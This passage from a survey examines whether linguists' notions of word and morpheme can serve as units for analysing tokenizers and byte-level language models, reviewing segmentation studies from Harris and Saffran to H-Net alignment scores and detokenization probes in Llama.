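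The third test, non-selectivity, works well for some pairs. Lezgian, a language of the Caucasus, has a past-tense ending "-na" that attaches only to certain verb stems, and a form "-ni" ("too", "even") that attaches to nouns, adjectives, verbs and whole clauses. By this test "-ni" should be a word, but it cannot stand alone or move, and nothing can separate it from the form before it. Similarly, the English possessive can follow a whole phrase, as in "anyone who likes children's ideas", which suggests that it is a word. But it merges with a plural "-s" in "anyone who likes kids' ideas", as an ending would.

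Linguists often combine several criteria to identify words. Haspelmath compares nine studies that do this and finds that they use different combinations. The two most common criteria, non-selectivity and non-coordinatability, each appear in six of the nine. The criteria in a published study usually agree, but that is weak evidence when the author was free to choose them. Haspelmath concludes that no single criterion is both necessary and sufficient, and that no combination matches the units linguists write as words. He sees no good basis for identifying words across languages.

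### How have linguists replied?

Matthew Dryer, who compares the grammars of hundreds of languages, agrees about the grammatical criteria and would go even further. But in *wordhood* (Dryer, 2017), a message to a linguists' mailing list, he argues that this does little harm to comparisons between languages, because people who describe a language mostly use phonological criteria to decide what to write as one word. In every language he has worked on, some boundaries are unclear under any criterion, but they are a small share of the total.

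Dryer also tested Haspelmath's suggestion that languages' apparent preference for suffixes over prefixes might only reflect spelling habits. Dryer looked at markers of tense and aspect in more than 500 languages. Some of these markers consist only of consonants or change shape with the verb stem, so almost any linguist would write them as attached. If spelling habits caused the preference, it should appear mainly among the remaining markers, which a linguist could have written separately. Languages with suffixes outnumber languages with prefixes by 181 to 67 in the first group and by 223 to 85 in the second. The ratios are about the same, so the preference looks real.

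The result shows that a generalisation about many languages can hold even if some boundaries are doubtful. It is less useful for placing a particular boundary, because phonological criteria can also conflict, as they do in Turkish.

Many linguists avoid the problem by defining the word separately for each language. This works for a grammar of Turkish, but it leaves no common unit for comparing Turkish with English. Spelling can hide the difficulty. Archi, a language of the Caucasus, has about 1.5 million forms per verb, most of them predictable by rule. A language whose tense and person markers are written separately also has a vast number of combinations, but they are spread over several "words". In Seychelles Creole, "Nou pa ti pe manz" means "We were not eating", and Haspelmath points out that "pa", "ti" and "pe" might well be prefixes. A researcher who compared word-level features in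 these two languages would be comparing Archi words with creole words that contain far less grammar.

Others treat "word" as a fuzzy concept. In 1913 Henry Sweet called "the" and "a" half-words. Haspelmath accepts that a fuzzy concept can be useful, but only if the cases cluster. If linguists placed a large sample of forms on a scale from fully attached to fully independent, and most fell into a few groups, those groups would deserve names. An even spread would make any dividing line arbitrary. In 2011 he knew of no systematic evidence for clusters. William Croft, replying in the same exchange as Dryer, expects the criteria to disagree but most strings people call words to hold together fairly well most of the time. He does not know which criteria would show this.

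Haspelmath eventually wrote a definition himself, in 2023, because linguists were clearly not going to give up the term. According to Grammaticon's *Concept* entry for "word", in an online collection of grammatical terms, a form is a word if it meets one of these conditions:

- It is a minimal form that can stand alone, such as "ouch".
- It is a clitic, which is a small dependent form, such as "the", that attaches to neighbours of several kinds.
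- It is a root (a minimal form for an action, object or property) or a compound, with all the affixes it requires and possibly others. Latin "lup-" ("wolf") is not a word, because it requires a case ending, but "lupus" is.

In the example sentence, "the" is a clitic, "cats" and "quietly" are roots with affixes, and "sat" is a root without one, so the definition divides the sentence into the same four words as the spaces do. Some of its limits are arbitrary. For example, German "Liebesbrief" ("love letter") does not count as a compound because an "-s-" comes between its two roots. The definition is not meant to describe a natural kind, and Grammaticon comments that a word defined this way can hardly be a basic concept of grammar. Researchers could use the definition to make sure they are counting the same units, but it gives them no reason to expect a language model to process those units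 as wholes.

### Units without a stretch of text, and units longer than a word

Peter Arkadiev, a morphologist who took part in the mailing-list exchange, considers morphemes even less well defined than words. "Cats" divides neatly into "cat" and "-s", but "sat" is harder to divide because it combines the meaning of "sit" with the past tense, and no separate part of it expresses only the past. If we say that the "a" does, then the verb is left as "s" and "t" with a gap between them.

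Haspelmath (2025), in *Roots and root classes in comparative grammar*, requires every root to be a continuous string. On this view, German "lauf" ("run") and "lief" ("ran") are two roots related by a vowel change, and by the same reasoning so are English "sit" and "sat". Every unit then has its own stretch of text, but the segmentation no longer shows that the two forms belong to one verb. An interpretability researcher can therefore match a past-tense feature to the "-ed" in "walked", but only to the whole word in "sat".

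Semitic languages regularly form related words by changing the vowels between and around the same consonants, which is exceptional in English. The Arabic forms "katab-naa" ("we wrote"), "na-ktub-u" ("we write"), "kaatib" ("writer") and "kitaab" ("book") share the consonants k-t-b, which linguists traditionally call the root. Under Haspelmath's definition, k-t-b is not a root because it is not continuous, and the four forms have four different roots.

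*Splintering Nonconcatenative Languages for Better Tokenization* (Gazit, Shmidman and colleagues, 2025) shows how a tokenizer can split a Hebrew root. The root for "work" has three letters, transliterated ʿ-b-d. They are adjacent in the word for "I worked", but in "to work", spelled l-ʿ-b-w-d, a "w" separates the last two. An ordinary byte-pair tokenizer with a vocabulary of 2,000 entries divides this word into "lʿ" and "bwd", so the root is split between two tokens.

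Their method, Splinter, rearranges each word before the tokenizer runs. It removes one letter at a time, preferring removals that tend to leave another existing word, until three letters remain. Each removed letter becomes a new symbol that records the letter and its position, so a program can restore the original spelling. The tokenizer then gives "to work" one token for the removed letters and one for the root. To check whether the new tokens better match how people process words, Gazit and colleagues compared them with data on how quickly and accurately people recognise Hebrew words. With Splinter, the correlation rose from 0.102 to 0.182 for a vocabulary of 800 and from 0.157 to 0.179 for one of 128,000. It was higher at every vocabulary size they tried, though all the correlations were weak.

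Hebrew is a relatively easy case, because its writers mostly leave out vowels and the root letters often end up close together. *FIDEL* (2026) describes a harder case, the Ethiopic script used for Amharic. It combines a consonant and its vowel in one character, so a root consonant can look different in each form of a word. Amharic has two verbs meaning "broke" from the same root, one for breaking a thing and one for breaking things repeatedly or into pieces. *What Do Tokenizer Comparisons Measure?* (2026) points out that no vocabulary made of character strings can have an entry that spells the root in both forms of such a pair. Similarly, a model that groups neighbouring bytes can learn the root, but none of its patches will contain only the root.

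Some units are longer than a word. "Spill the beans" means to reveal a secret, and speakers have to learn the phrase as a whole because they can't work out that meaning from "spill" and "beans". Grammatically, it is still three words, and its verb still takes the past tense, as in "spilled the beans". A list of fixed strings would therefore miss some uses of the idiom, and splitting it into words would divide its meaning among parts that don't have it.

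### Finding units from statistics

In 1955 Zellig Harris proposed a way to find boundaries without defining a word. He took the beginning of an utterance and counted how many different phonemes (the distinct speech sounds of a language) could come next. He then added one phoneme and counted again. Few phonemes can come next inside a word, but almost any can follow a complete word, so he put boundaries where the count peaks.

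Letters will do for a small example. Suppose the whole language consists of seven utterances: "the cat sat", "the cat ran", "the cat fell", "the cats sat", "the cats ran", "the dog sat" and "the hen ran". We remove the spaces and work through "thecatssat":

| Text so far | Possible next letters | Count |
|---|---|---|
| t | h | 1 |
| th | e | 1 |
| the | c, d, h | 3 |
| thec | a | 1 |
| theca | t | 1 |
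| thecat | s, r, f | 3 |
| thecats | a, s, r | 3 |
| thecatss | a | 1 |
| thecatssa | t | 1 |

Boundaries at the high counts give "the", "cat", "s" and "sat", which are the right morphemes. But "the cat sat" begins with the same seven letters as "the cats sat", so it gets the same boundaries in those letters and is wrongly split into "the", "cat", "s" and "at". No amount of data would fix this, because the count depends only on earlier text. Byte-level models that place boundaries without looking ahead have the same limitation.

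Harris's example was "He's clever". He found 9 possible phonemes after "h", 14 after the next phoneme and 29 after the complete "he". The count was again 29 after "he's", then fell to 11 and 7 as "clever" began. 田中 and 靳 explain in *音素から形態素へ* that large text collections did not exist yet, so Harris got these counts by asking speakers for utterances that began with each sequence and analysing them by hand.

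Counting continuations gives common and rare ones equal weight, whereas entropy, which BLT uses to place patch boundaries, takes their probabilities into account. If all the continuations are equally likely, entropy increases with the count, from 2.8 bits for 7 continuations to 4.9 bits for 29. Entropy patching is thus a probabilistic version of Harris's method, applied to bytes.

In *Finding Structure in Time*, Elman (1990) trained a small recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from one step to the next, to predict each letter in a stream of words without spaces. The vocabulary had only 15 words. The network's prediction error was high at the first letter of a word, fell through the rest of the word and rose again at the start of the next. Prediction error measures how unexpected the next letter was, so unlike entropy, it is available only after that letter arrives.

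Do people use such statistics? In 1996 Jenny Saffran, Richard Aslin and Elissa Newport tested eight-month-old infants on an artificial language of four three-syllable words, including "bidaku" and "padoti". A speech synthesizer produced the words for two minutes in random order, with no pauses or changes of stress. The only cue was the transitional probability, the chance that one syllable follows another:

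$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{\text{number of times } y \text{ follows } x}{\text{number of times } x \text{ occurs}}$$

Within a word, the probability of the next syllable given the current one was 1, since "da" always followed "bi". Across a word boundary, it was about one third, because any of the other three words could come next.

The researchers then played single items repeatedly and measured how long each infant kept listening. In the first experiment, 24 infants listened for an average of 7.97 seconds to words and 8.85 seconds to the same syllables in orders they had never heard. The second experiment, with another 24 infants, made a harder comparison, between words and part-words. A part-word joined the end of one word to the start of another, as "kupado" would in the stream above. The infants listened to words for 6.77 seconds and to part-words for 7.60. They evidently found the part-words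 less familiar, although they had heard those syllables in that order.

But part-words had also been less frequent than words, so the infants might have been tracking frequency alone. In 1998, Saffran and her colleagues made the tested words and part-words equally frequent, and infants still told them apart. Both experiments used only a few words of equal length, which makes the task much easier than learning from ordinary speech.

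Sharon Goldwater, Thomas Griffiths and Mark Johnson took a different approach in 2009. Instead of looking for boundaries one at a time, their Bayesian model looks for a set of words that explains the whole collection of speech. In the simpler of two versions, the probability that the next word is $w$ depends on how often $w$ has already occurred:

$$P(w) = \frac{n_w + \alpha P_0(w)}{n + \alpha}$$

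Here $n_w$ is the number of times $w$ has occurred among the $n$ words so far, $P_0(w)$ is the probability of building $w$ from scratch out of phonemes, and $\alpha$ controls how readily the model adds new words. Suppose $n$ is 980, $\alpha$ is 20 and $P_0$ is one in a million. A word that has occurred ten times has a probability of about 0.01, while a new one has a probability of 0.00000002, so reusing the old word is about 500,000 times more probable than adding the new one. Long words have a low $P_0$, which makes the model less likely to store whole sentences as words. To find a good segmentation, a program goes through the text many times and re-evaluates each possible boundary given all the others.

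Goldwater and colleagues tested the model on phonemic transcriptions of English speech to young children, and scored it with F1. This measure combines precision $P$, the share of the model's words that are correct, with recall $R$, the share of the correct words that the model finds:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The simple version scored only 54%, because it merged common sequences such as "what's that" into single words. It treats each word as independent of the one before, so it can capture how often "that" follows "what's" only by storing the two together. A second version, in which the probability of a word depends on the previous word, scored 72% on the same text. Changing only the assumption about how units combine was enough to make the units shorter.

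### Word boundaries in modern language models

Goriely and Buttery (2025), in *BabyLM's First Words*, update this research with models that use the GPT-2 design but take phonemes as input. They trained small models on transcriptions of speech around children in 31 languages, removing word boundaries but keeping utterance boundaries. The smallest models had 400,000 parameters and were trained on about 20,000 words. The largest, for English only, had 19 million parameters and was trained on about 5 million words.

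They tried four cues for placing boundaries: entropy, prediction error, the rank of the actual next phoneme among the model's predictions, and the probability that the utterance would end at that point. They included the last cue because an utterance can end only where a word ends, so a model that has learned what the ends of utterances sound like should also react to the ends of words. For each cue, they placed boundaries where its value peaked, exceeded a threshold, or rose by a large enough amount. BLT uses the last two rules.

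In every language, the trained models did significantly better than untrained ones. The most successful cue was usually the probability that the utterance would end, which gave the best result for 38 of the 60 models. Entropy was best for only 9. Goriely and Buttery also built tokenizers that merge phonemes according to these cues instead of frequency, and trained a model with each. On a test of distinguishing grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, the model with an ordinary byte-pair tokenizer scored 74.7. Merging by entropy raised the score to 77.6, and merging by the probability of an utterance ending raised it to 85.6. On a second grammar test, the gains were only about one point. Goriely and Buttery suggest trying the other cues in BLT.

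Goriely and Buttery also trained probes to tell the last phoneme of a word from phonemes inside it. The classes were the same size, so guessing should give 50%, but a probe on an untrained Italian model reached 68%, compared with 51% for French. Four vowels end 84% of Italian words, so a phoneme's identity alone helps predict whether it ends a word. Word length also distorts the segmentation scores. Untrained models, which place boundaries more or less at random, scored an F1 of 55 on Cantonese, which has 2.4 phonemes per word, and 20 on Quechua, which has 6.2. Comparing boundary scores between languages therefore requires an untrained baseline for each.

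The correct answers in this study come from spelling, which brings back the problem of defining a word. Suppose a model divides "thecatssatquietly" into morphemes: "the", "cat", "s", "sat", "quiet" and "ly". Three of its five boundaries match the spaces in normal spelling. Its precision is 60% and its recall 100%, for an F1 of 75%, even though every boundary is linguistically sensible. Goriely and Buttery acknowledge that such methods may be finding morphemes, and that young children may treat some predictable phrases as single units. A low score can therefore mean that the boundaries are poor or that they mark another kind of unit.

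### Which tests can an analyst borrow?

Linguists have not found a unit that suits every purpose, but their methods can help a researcher to check a proposed one. The simplest is to have several people divide the same text independently, as in the Kharia experiment. Raw agreement is misleading here, because most positions in a text are not boundaries and annotators will agree on those easily. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

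$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

In this formula, $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose one person divides "thecatssatquietly" into words and another divides it into morphemes. They agree on 14 of the 16 places where a boundary could go, or 87.5%. Chance alone would give 62%, so kappa is 0.67. If kappa is low even when the annotators have clear instructions, people probably can't recognise the unit reliably. A high kappa shows only that the annotators can apply the instructions.

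Agreement between criteria is better evidence, provided the researcher chooses the criteria in advance and reports the ones that fail. Otherwise the result has the same weakness as the nine studies that Haspelmath compared. The criteria should also differ in kind. Entropy and prediction error come from the same predictions and often peak together, so their agreement adds little. A boundary has stronger support if it appears in both human annotations and a model's entropy.

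Goldwater's model is based on the principle of reuse. A real unit should turn up in new surroundings, as plural "-s" does with thousands of nouns. The variety of those surroundings matters more than the total count, because a sequence of several units, such as "what's that", can also be frequent. Rare units can wrongly fail this test. Haspelmath quotes an example from a 1949 textbook, the "cran-" in "cranberry", which occurs in no other word but looks like a unit when "cranberry" is compared with "blueberry" and "blackberry".

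Finally, a researcher can ask whether the meaning of a span follows from its parts. One way to check is to replace a part with something similar. Changing "spill the beans" to "spill the peas" loses the meaning of revealing a secret, so the idiom has to be described as a whole. Haspelmath rejects this as a test for words, because idioms would count as words and many ordinary words, such as "quietly", would not. But it is useful for deciding which stretches of text to keep whole, whether or not they are words.

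## Do the units that models choose match words and morphemes?

Byte-level models are trained to predict text and, in H-Net's case, to keep patches near a target length. Neither goal refers to words or morphemes, but the models could still choose units that people recognise, because the start of a word is hard to predict and endings such as "-ing" recur often. Vemula and Krishnamurthy (2026) ran the broadest test so far in *What Tokens are Learned when Tokenization is Optimized Jointly with Language Modeling?* They trained H-Nets and subword segmental models in 18 languages and compared the resulting units with morphemes.

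### How does the alignment score work?

They used MorphScore, which measures morphological alignment, or how closely a segmentation's boundaries match those of morphemes. *Evaluating Morphological Alignment of Tokenizers in 70 Languages* (Arnett, Hudspeth and O'Connor, 2025) describes the current version. Its reference segmentations come from Universal Dependencies, a collection of texts in which annotators have recorded each word's dictionary form. The longest string that a word shares with its dictionary form counts as the stem, and any remaining letters count as a prefix or suffix. For example, the dictionary form of "launched" is "launch", so the reference segmentation is "launch" plus "ed".

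For "reaping", the reference is "reap" plus "ing", which has one boundary. Precision, recall and F1 here count boundaries rather than whole words.

| Segmentation | Correct boundaries | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reaping | none placed | undefined | 0 | depends on the rule |
| rea + ping | 0 of 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| re + ap + ing | 1 of 2 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.67 |
| reap + ing | 1 of 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
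| r + e + a + p + i + n + g | 1 of 6 | 0.17 | 1 | 0.29 |

The first row matters a good deal for H-Nets. If a model leaves a word whole, there is no boundary to check, so researchers need a rule for scoring such words. Arnett and colleagues let users either count these words as fully correct or exclude them, and recommend excluding them. *Rethinking Tokenization for Rich Morphology* (2025), an earlier study that Vemula and Krishnamurthy both worked on, also excludes them.

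The reference has its own limits, apart from linguists' doubts about the morpheme. It skips irregular forms such as "sat" and allows at most a prefix, a stem and a suffix. Turkish "evlerimde" ("in my houses") has four morphemes, "ev", "ler", "im" and "de", but the reference would split it only into "ev" and "lerimde". A model that found all four would score only 0.5. *MoirfEolas and CríochScore* (2026), a study of Irish tokenization, repeats this criticism, and *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology* (2025) argues that the boundaries the score ignores may matter even more than the ones it checks.

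### What did small models learn in 18 languages?

Vemula and Krishnamurthy started with 250,000 English sentences, mostly from news. They adjusted the amount of text in the other languages for how many bytes each needs to express the same content. Tamil, for example, needs 2.7 times as many as English. Nine of the languages, including Tamil and Turkish, are agglutinative, meaning they build long words from strings of morphemes. The H-Nets had about 3 million parameters and the segmental models about 2 million. The study compared these models with more than ten fixed tokenizers, including byte-pair encoding, UnigramLM (which selects the vocabulary that makes the training text most probable) and Morfessor (which looks for morphemes in unannotated text).

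The H-Nets scored below 0.1 in every language. The segmental models ranged from about 0.26 in Telugu to 0.65 in Hindi, with English at around 0.5. They generally matched morphemes better than byte-pair encoding. They had the best scores in Malayalam and Turkish, although the Malayalam test has only 131 words. In other languages they often scored lower than UnigramLM and Morfessor.

Some of the segmental models' errors come from the test or from the models' design. The reference segmentation of the Hindi word "kāryakartāoṃ" ("workers") is "kāryakartā" plus "oṃ". The model split it into "kārya", "kartā" and "oṃ", roughly "work", "doer" and a plural ending, and scored 0.67 for a segmentation that many linguists would accept. The models also could not use pieces longer than five characters. "Veteran" has seven letters, so the best possible score on "Veterans" was 0.67, which the model achieved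 with "Vet", "eran" and "s".

The Hebrew score of about 0.63 also can't support Vemula and Krishnamurthy's inference that the model identifies roots and vowel patterns. The reference contains only words that divide into adjacent pieces, and their Hebrew examples test endings such as plural "-im", so a model could score well without representing any roots.

In Tamil, the average alignment score rose to a middling level during training, then fell to about 0.3. By step 450, the model split "vakuttu" correctly into "vaku" and "ttu". By step 7,150, it split the word into "va", "kutt" and "u", where the last piece is a vowel sign cut off from its consonant. Indonesian followed the same pattern. The word "perumahan" ("housing") contains "rumah" ("house"), and the model first split it into "pe", "rumah" and "an", but later split it into "per", "umah" and "an".

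Vemula and Krishnamurthy suggest that the model gained something by giving up alignment, which is plausible because training rewards only prediction. But the switch may have been slight. These examples show just one of the many segmentations whose probabilities the model adds up at each step. If the correct split fell from 45% of the total to 40%, another could overtake it with little change in the model.

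### Why do larger H-Nets look more sensible?

The H-Nets' low scores are harder to interpret, because a model can miss a morpheme boundary either by leaving the word whole or by cutting it in the wrong place. Both seem to have happened. Vemula and Krishnamurthy note that their H-Nets mostly cut at spaces, but they also report about 5 to 5.5 units per word in agglutinative languages such as Tamil and Telugu. (Their average unit length for non-Latin scripts, 17 to 18.5 characters, is impossible if there are five units to a word. The figures could be compatible if the length is an average over distinct units, so that a rare long unit counts as much as a common short one.)

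H-Net's length target may cause many of the extra cuts because it counts bytes. "Vakuttu" has seven characters and 21 bytes in Tamil script, while "reaping" has seven bytes. With a target of six bytes, the Tamil word would be three or four units long and the English word about one. Vemula and Krishnamurthy also list a ratio loss weight of 1.0, compared with 0.03 in the original H-Net. If the two weights are comparable, the target constrained their models far more strongly.

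The sample units from Hwang and colleagues, such as "the backbone", look much more sensible. Their models had 680 million to 1.6 billion parameters, at least 200 times as many as the small H-Nets, and were trained on 100 billion tokens of English. But their evidence is a visualisation of one short passage, with no alignment score.

MorphScore would give these models no credit for such units anyway, because it checks boundaries inside words, and neither " reaping" nor "the backbone" has one there. If an H-Net split text perfectly into English words, MorphScore would exclude those words or count them as failures, unless the researcher chose to give whole words full marks. The two studies therefore conflict less than they seem to, since one measured morphemes and the other displayed words and phrases.

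A result from Persian suggests that size or training data also matters. *H-NET++* (Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama, 2025) reports an F1 of 68.4% for an H-Net with 248 million parameters, while the small Persian H-Net in the 18-language study scored below 10%. The 68.4% was measured against a different reference, a set of 2,000 hand-annotated sentences that focused on compounds and clitics. Persian spelling also makes the task easier because it marks many of these boundaries with an invisible character. The paper's own model, H-Net++, reached 73.8%, but part of its training rewarded boundaries that matched a rule-based analyser's. Its units are therefore not evidence of what a model finds unaided, although the paper describes them that way.

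Even a large model can choose units that do not match words or morphemes. Dang and colleagues show a 1.3-billion-parameter H-Net that split "checking" into "ch" and "ecking" and put the following "the" in the same unit as "ecking". It also split "model" into three units. Their version with a changing length target kept both words whole, which is easier to read but still does not separate "check" from "-ing".

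### Do models need morphemes to predict well?

In *Subword Segmental BabyLMs*, Meyer (2026) trained larger segmental models for a competition that limits training text to roughly what a child might hear, either 10 or 100 million words. SubSegGPT predicts text from left to right, while SubSegDeBERTa fills in masked words using the text on both sides. Both have around 100 million parameters or more.

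Meyer compared the models' boundaries with English morpheme annotations throughout training on the smaller dataset. Alignment increased overall but remained weak. It was well above the 11.6% F1 that random boundaries would get at the same number of pieces per word, and well below Morfessor's 42.9%. Alignment improved for some words and worsened for others. In "six little taxis standing in a row", SubSegGPT began with "ta xis" and "stand ing" and ended with "ta xi s" and "s tandi ng", separating the plural ending but no longer separating "-ing".

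SubSegGPT also produced "playi ng", "jumpi ng", "runni ng" and "putti ng". In each case the longer piece has five letters, the maximum this model allows. That limit probably explains these boundaries better than anything about English verbs does. Meyer acknowledges that the limit affects words such as "kitchen", which the models cannot leave whole.

The models did well on several tests despite their weak alignment. After training on 100 million words, SubSegDeBERTa averaged 53.7% on tests that needed no further training, compared with 49.4% for a similar model with a fixed tokenizer. SubSegGPT had a much smaller lead over its counterpart, 50.8% to 50.6%. After further training on specific tasks, the fixed-tokenizer version of DeBERTa scored slightly higher than SubSegDeBERTa. The segmental models used a learning rate ten times higher than their counterparts, and training SubSegDeBERTa took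 about five times as much GPU time, so their units may not explain all of the improvement.

Better alignment does not reliably improve performance. Arnett and colleagues compared the alignment of several models' tokenizers with the models' scores on seven tasks. Recall explained 2.4% of the variation in performance and precision explained 0.5%, with better alignment linked to slightly worse performance. Vemula and Krishnamurthy used the segmental models' boundaries to prepare text for byte-pair encoding, then trained small models on the resulting tokens. Accuracy at labelling English parts of speech was 95.09% with or without the extra step. Average uncertainty per token fell sharply, but this measure can't be compared fairly between models that use different tokens.

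### Can a model change its boundaries and keep its knowledge?

If alignment matters so little for performance, perhaps researchers could move a model's boundaries without damaging what it has learned. Haltiuk (2026), in *Disentangling Language Modeling and Boundaries*, proposes that they can do so almost independently. The proposal centres on Bolmo, whose decoder predicts each byte together with a marker for whether the byte ends a patch:

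$$p(b) = \sum_m p(b,m), \qquad p(m) = \sum_b p(b,m)$$

Here $b$ is the next byte and $m$ is the marker. Suppose that after "the cat" Bolmo gives a probability of 0.5 to an "s" that ends a patch and 0.1 to an "s" that doesn't, so the total probability of "s" is 0.6. Changing the two values to 0.2 and 0.4 would make a boundary after the "s" less likely without changing the prediction of the text.

Haltiuk expects changing the boundaries to be harder than it sounds, because they also determine what the main network receives. If "cats" and "sat" become one patch, the network has to process a vector unlike those it trained on.

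Haltiuk compares two models' boundaries using a divergence of $1-F_1$. If one model splits "the cats sat quietly" into four words and another also separates "quiet" from "ly", they share three boundaries and the second has one extra, so $F_1$ is 0.86 and the divergence is 0.14. By this measure, Bolmo's boundaries barely differ from those of the tokenizer it was converted from, so its units match morphemes about as well as that tokenizer's do. This suggests that a model can easily learn a given set of boundaries, but it isn't evidence that a trained model can switch to a new set.

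Haltiuk proposes two experiments to settle the matter. The first would train one Bolmo model to imitate another's byte predictions, then check whether it had gained that model's abilities and kept its own boundaries. The second would retrain the boundary predictors while holding the byte predictions fixed. Haltiuk had run neither experiment, and no results seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

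Related work offers only partial evidence. *Cross-Tokenizer LLM Distillation through a Byte-Level Interface* (2026) transfers knowledge between models with different tokenizers by giving the learning model a temporary byte output. This resembles the first experiment, but the learning model still uses a fixed tokenizer.

Bao, Leng and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models*, come closer to the second. They converted Llama and Qwen models into H-Nets in steps. They first trained the new model with the original tokenizer's boundaries, then froze the main network while a routing module learned to predict those boundaries. Learning boundaries separately worked, though the main network had already been trained on them. When they trained everything at once, the two goals competed and results worsened on every test.

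Bao and colleagues' Qwen model also scored 70.2% on a broad knowledge test with the tokenizer's exact boundaries, but 66.8% at a later stage with learned ones. They attribute the difference to the boundaries. If they are right, even boundaries that closely imitate the tokenizer's can lower performance, and retraining a model to use whole words would probably change more than its units.

### What should an analyst make of low alignment?

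Features can be readable even when units align poorly with words and morphemes. A boundary between "jumpi" and "ng" scores zero for alignment, but if a model regularly splits such verbs before "ng", people could easily learn to recognise that unit as a sign of "-ing". The vector at a unit can also contain information about earlier text, so a feature there might represent the whole word.

Ordinary tokens don't align well with morphemes either. For five widely used tokenizers, including those of Llama 3 and Gemma 3, Arnett and colleagues found an average precision of 0.11 to 0.23 across languages. Researchers have still found readable features in models with tokenizers. Most of that evidence is in English, which ranked second of 22 languages for alignment in an earlier version of the score, according to *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology*. The evidence may not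 carry over to languages such as Tamil.

The way a unit departs from words and morphemes affects how easily a person can label it. A person can name "checking" or "the backbone" even though neither matches a single morpheme. "Ecking the" is harder to label because it joins most of one word to the whole of another, and a labeller who saw only that stretch might describe either. An analyst should therefore report separately the shares of units that are whole words, are parts of words, or cross a word boundary. Comparing these shares with those produced by randomly placed boundaries of the same frequency, as Meyer does for morphemes, would show how much of the match is due to chance.

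Analysts should also record which checkpoint produced the units. In the Tamil model, a feature labelled at the unit "ttu" early in training would have no matching unit in the same word later, even if the model still represented that ending.

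## Does a model compute with its input units or with units it builds inside?

If a model combines the pieces of a word in its first few layers and then works with the whole word, a badly placed split in the input may hardly matter to a researcher studying a later layer. Researchers have tested whether models do this by reading words and word boundaries from activations, and by editing activations to see what the models can no longer do.

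### Hidden units that track boundaries

The first detailed evidence comes from models that read characters. In *Tabula nearly rasa*, Hahn and Baroni (2019) trained networks to predict the next letter of English, German and Italian Wikipedia text with all the spaces removed. Their setup resembles Elman's from 1990 but uses far more text, between 463 million and 2.3 billion words. Their better models were LSTMs, recurrent networks that can hold information over long stretches.

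Hahn and Baroni then searched for hidden units that respond to the ends of words. A hidden unit is a single number in the model's activation, not a unit of analysis. They measured how each hidden unit's value correlated with whether a word ended at the current letter. The best hidden units had correlations of 0.58 in English, 0.69 in German and 0.57 in Italian. They then marked a word end wherever the best unit's value passed a threshold, and compared the result with a probe that reads the whole layer.

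| Language | One hidden unit, running text (F1) | Full layer, running text (F1) | One hidden unit, new words (accuracy) | Full layer, new words (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 87.7% | 93.0% | 77.5% | 90.0% |
| German | 86.6% | 91.9% | 80.8% | 79.7% |
| Italian | 85.6% | 92.2% | 75.5% | 82.9% |

The test on running text is fairly easy, because a probe can do well by learning the ends of a few very common words. For the stricter test, Hahn and Baroni used different words in the training and test data, and equal numbers of boundaries and other positions, so guessing would give 50%. The single hidden unit still works on new words, but in English it scores 12.5 points below the full layer, so much of what the model represents about boundaries must lie in other units.

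In German, 24 of the 30 boundaries the model missed most often were inside common grammatical sequences such as "bis zu" ("up to") and "je nach" ("depending on"), and three were inside city names such as "Los Angeles". Many of the extra boundaries it added separated prefixes, suffixes or parts of compounds, such as "Haupt" ("main") in "Hauptstadt" ("capital city"). Hahn and Baroni conclude that the model tracks linguistic boundaries at several levels, including morphemes and fixed phrases. Frequent strings also mislead it. It cut "sie" ("she") out of "sieben" ("seven"), and in English it placed a boundary after "but" in the surname "Buttrich", before it had read the rest of the name.

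These results are correlations. Hahn and Baroni did not remove the hidden unit to test whether the model's predictions got worse, so the model might represent boundaries without relying on it. Later studies of tokenized models include that kind of test.

### How do tokenized models rebuild words?

A tokenizer can split "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness", which doesn't match the word's meaningful parts. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) studied how a model's early layers combine such pieces into a representation of the whole word, a process called detokenization. Most of their numbers come from Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers.

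Kaplan and colleagues first tested whether the model distinguishes words from nonwords. They took 10,000 English words of two to four tokens and made nonwords by shuffling the tokens among them, keeping endings such as "ing" at the end. A nearest-neighbour classifier then used the model's activations to label each item as a word or nonword. At the last token, it was right 89% of the time in layer 13. At the next-to-last token of longer words, its best accuracy was 61%. They take this as evidence that the model recognises complete words and not just common token sequences. But activations at the next-to-last token also reflect less of the word, so some drop would occur under either explanation.

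A harder test is whether the vector identifies the particular word. "Cats" has its own token in Llama 2, but Kaplan and colleagues split it into "ca" and "ts" and compared the vector at "ts" with the stored input vector of every token in the vocabulary. In layer 15, the closest match was the original word for more than 80% of words split this way. When they introduced a typo instead, the closest match was the correctly spelled word in about 40% of cases.

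Words without their own token have no stored vector to compare with, so Kaplan and colleagues inserted the vector from the word's last token into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat the word twice. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the full word in up to 64% of cases, although it had never received such a vector as input. For 22.6% of the words, no layer's vector produced the full word. The prompt may have missed some words that the model represents, but a researcher shouldn't assume that every word ends up in a single vector.

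To test whether the model needs these representations, Kaplan and colleagues edited the feedforward part of each layer, which processes each position separately. They split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing", found the few feedforward updates that resembled the whole word, and deleted them. The share of words they could read from the last piece fell from 85% to 18%, while deleting the same number of random updates made little difference. They also asked the model for the capitals of countries whose names they had split in two. Accuracy was 88% without deletions, 74% with random deletions and 41% when they deleted the updates that resembled the country's name. The whole-word representation therefore contributes to the answer.

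### What happens to the pieces?

Once a model has built a word, it may make little further use of the word's tokens. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B to identify the token at the current position, or one of its neighbours, from a single activation. At the last token of names, the probes' accuracy dropped sharply in the early layers, both for that token and for the ones before it. The researchers had expected the vector at "Wars" in "Star Wars" to contain "Star". The same drop, which they call erasure, occurred at the last token of ordinary multi-token words but not at other positions.

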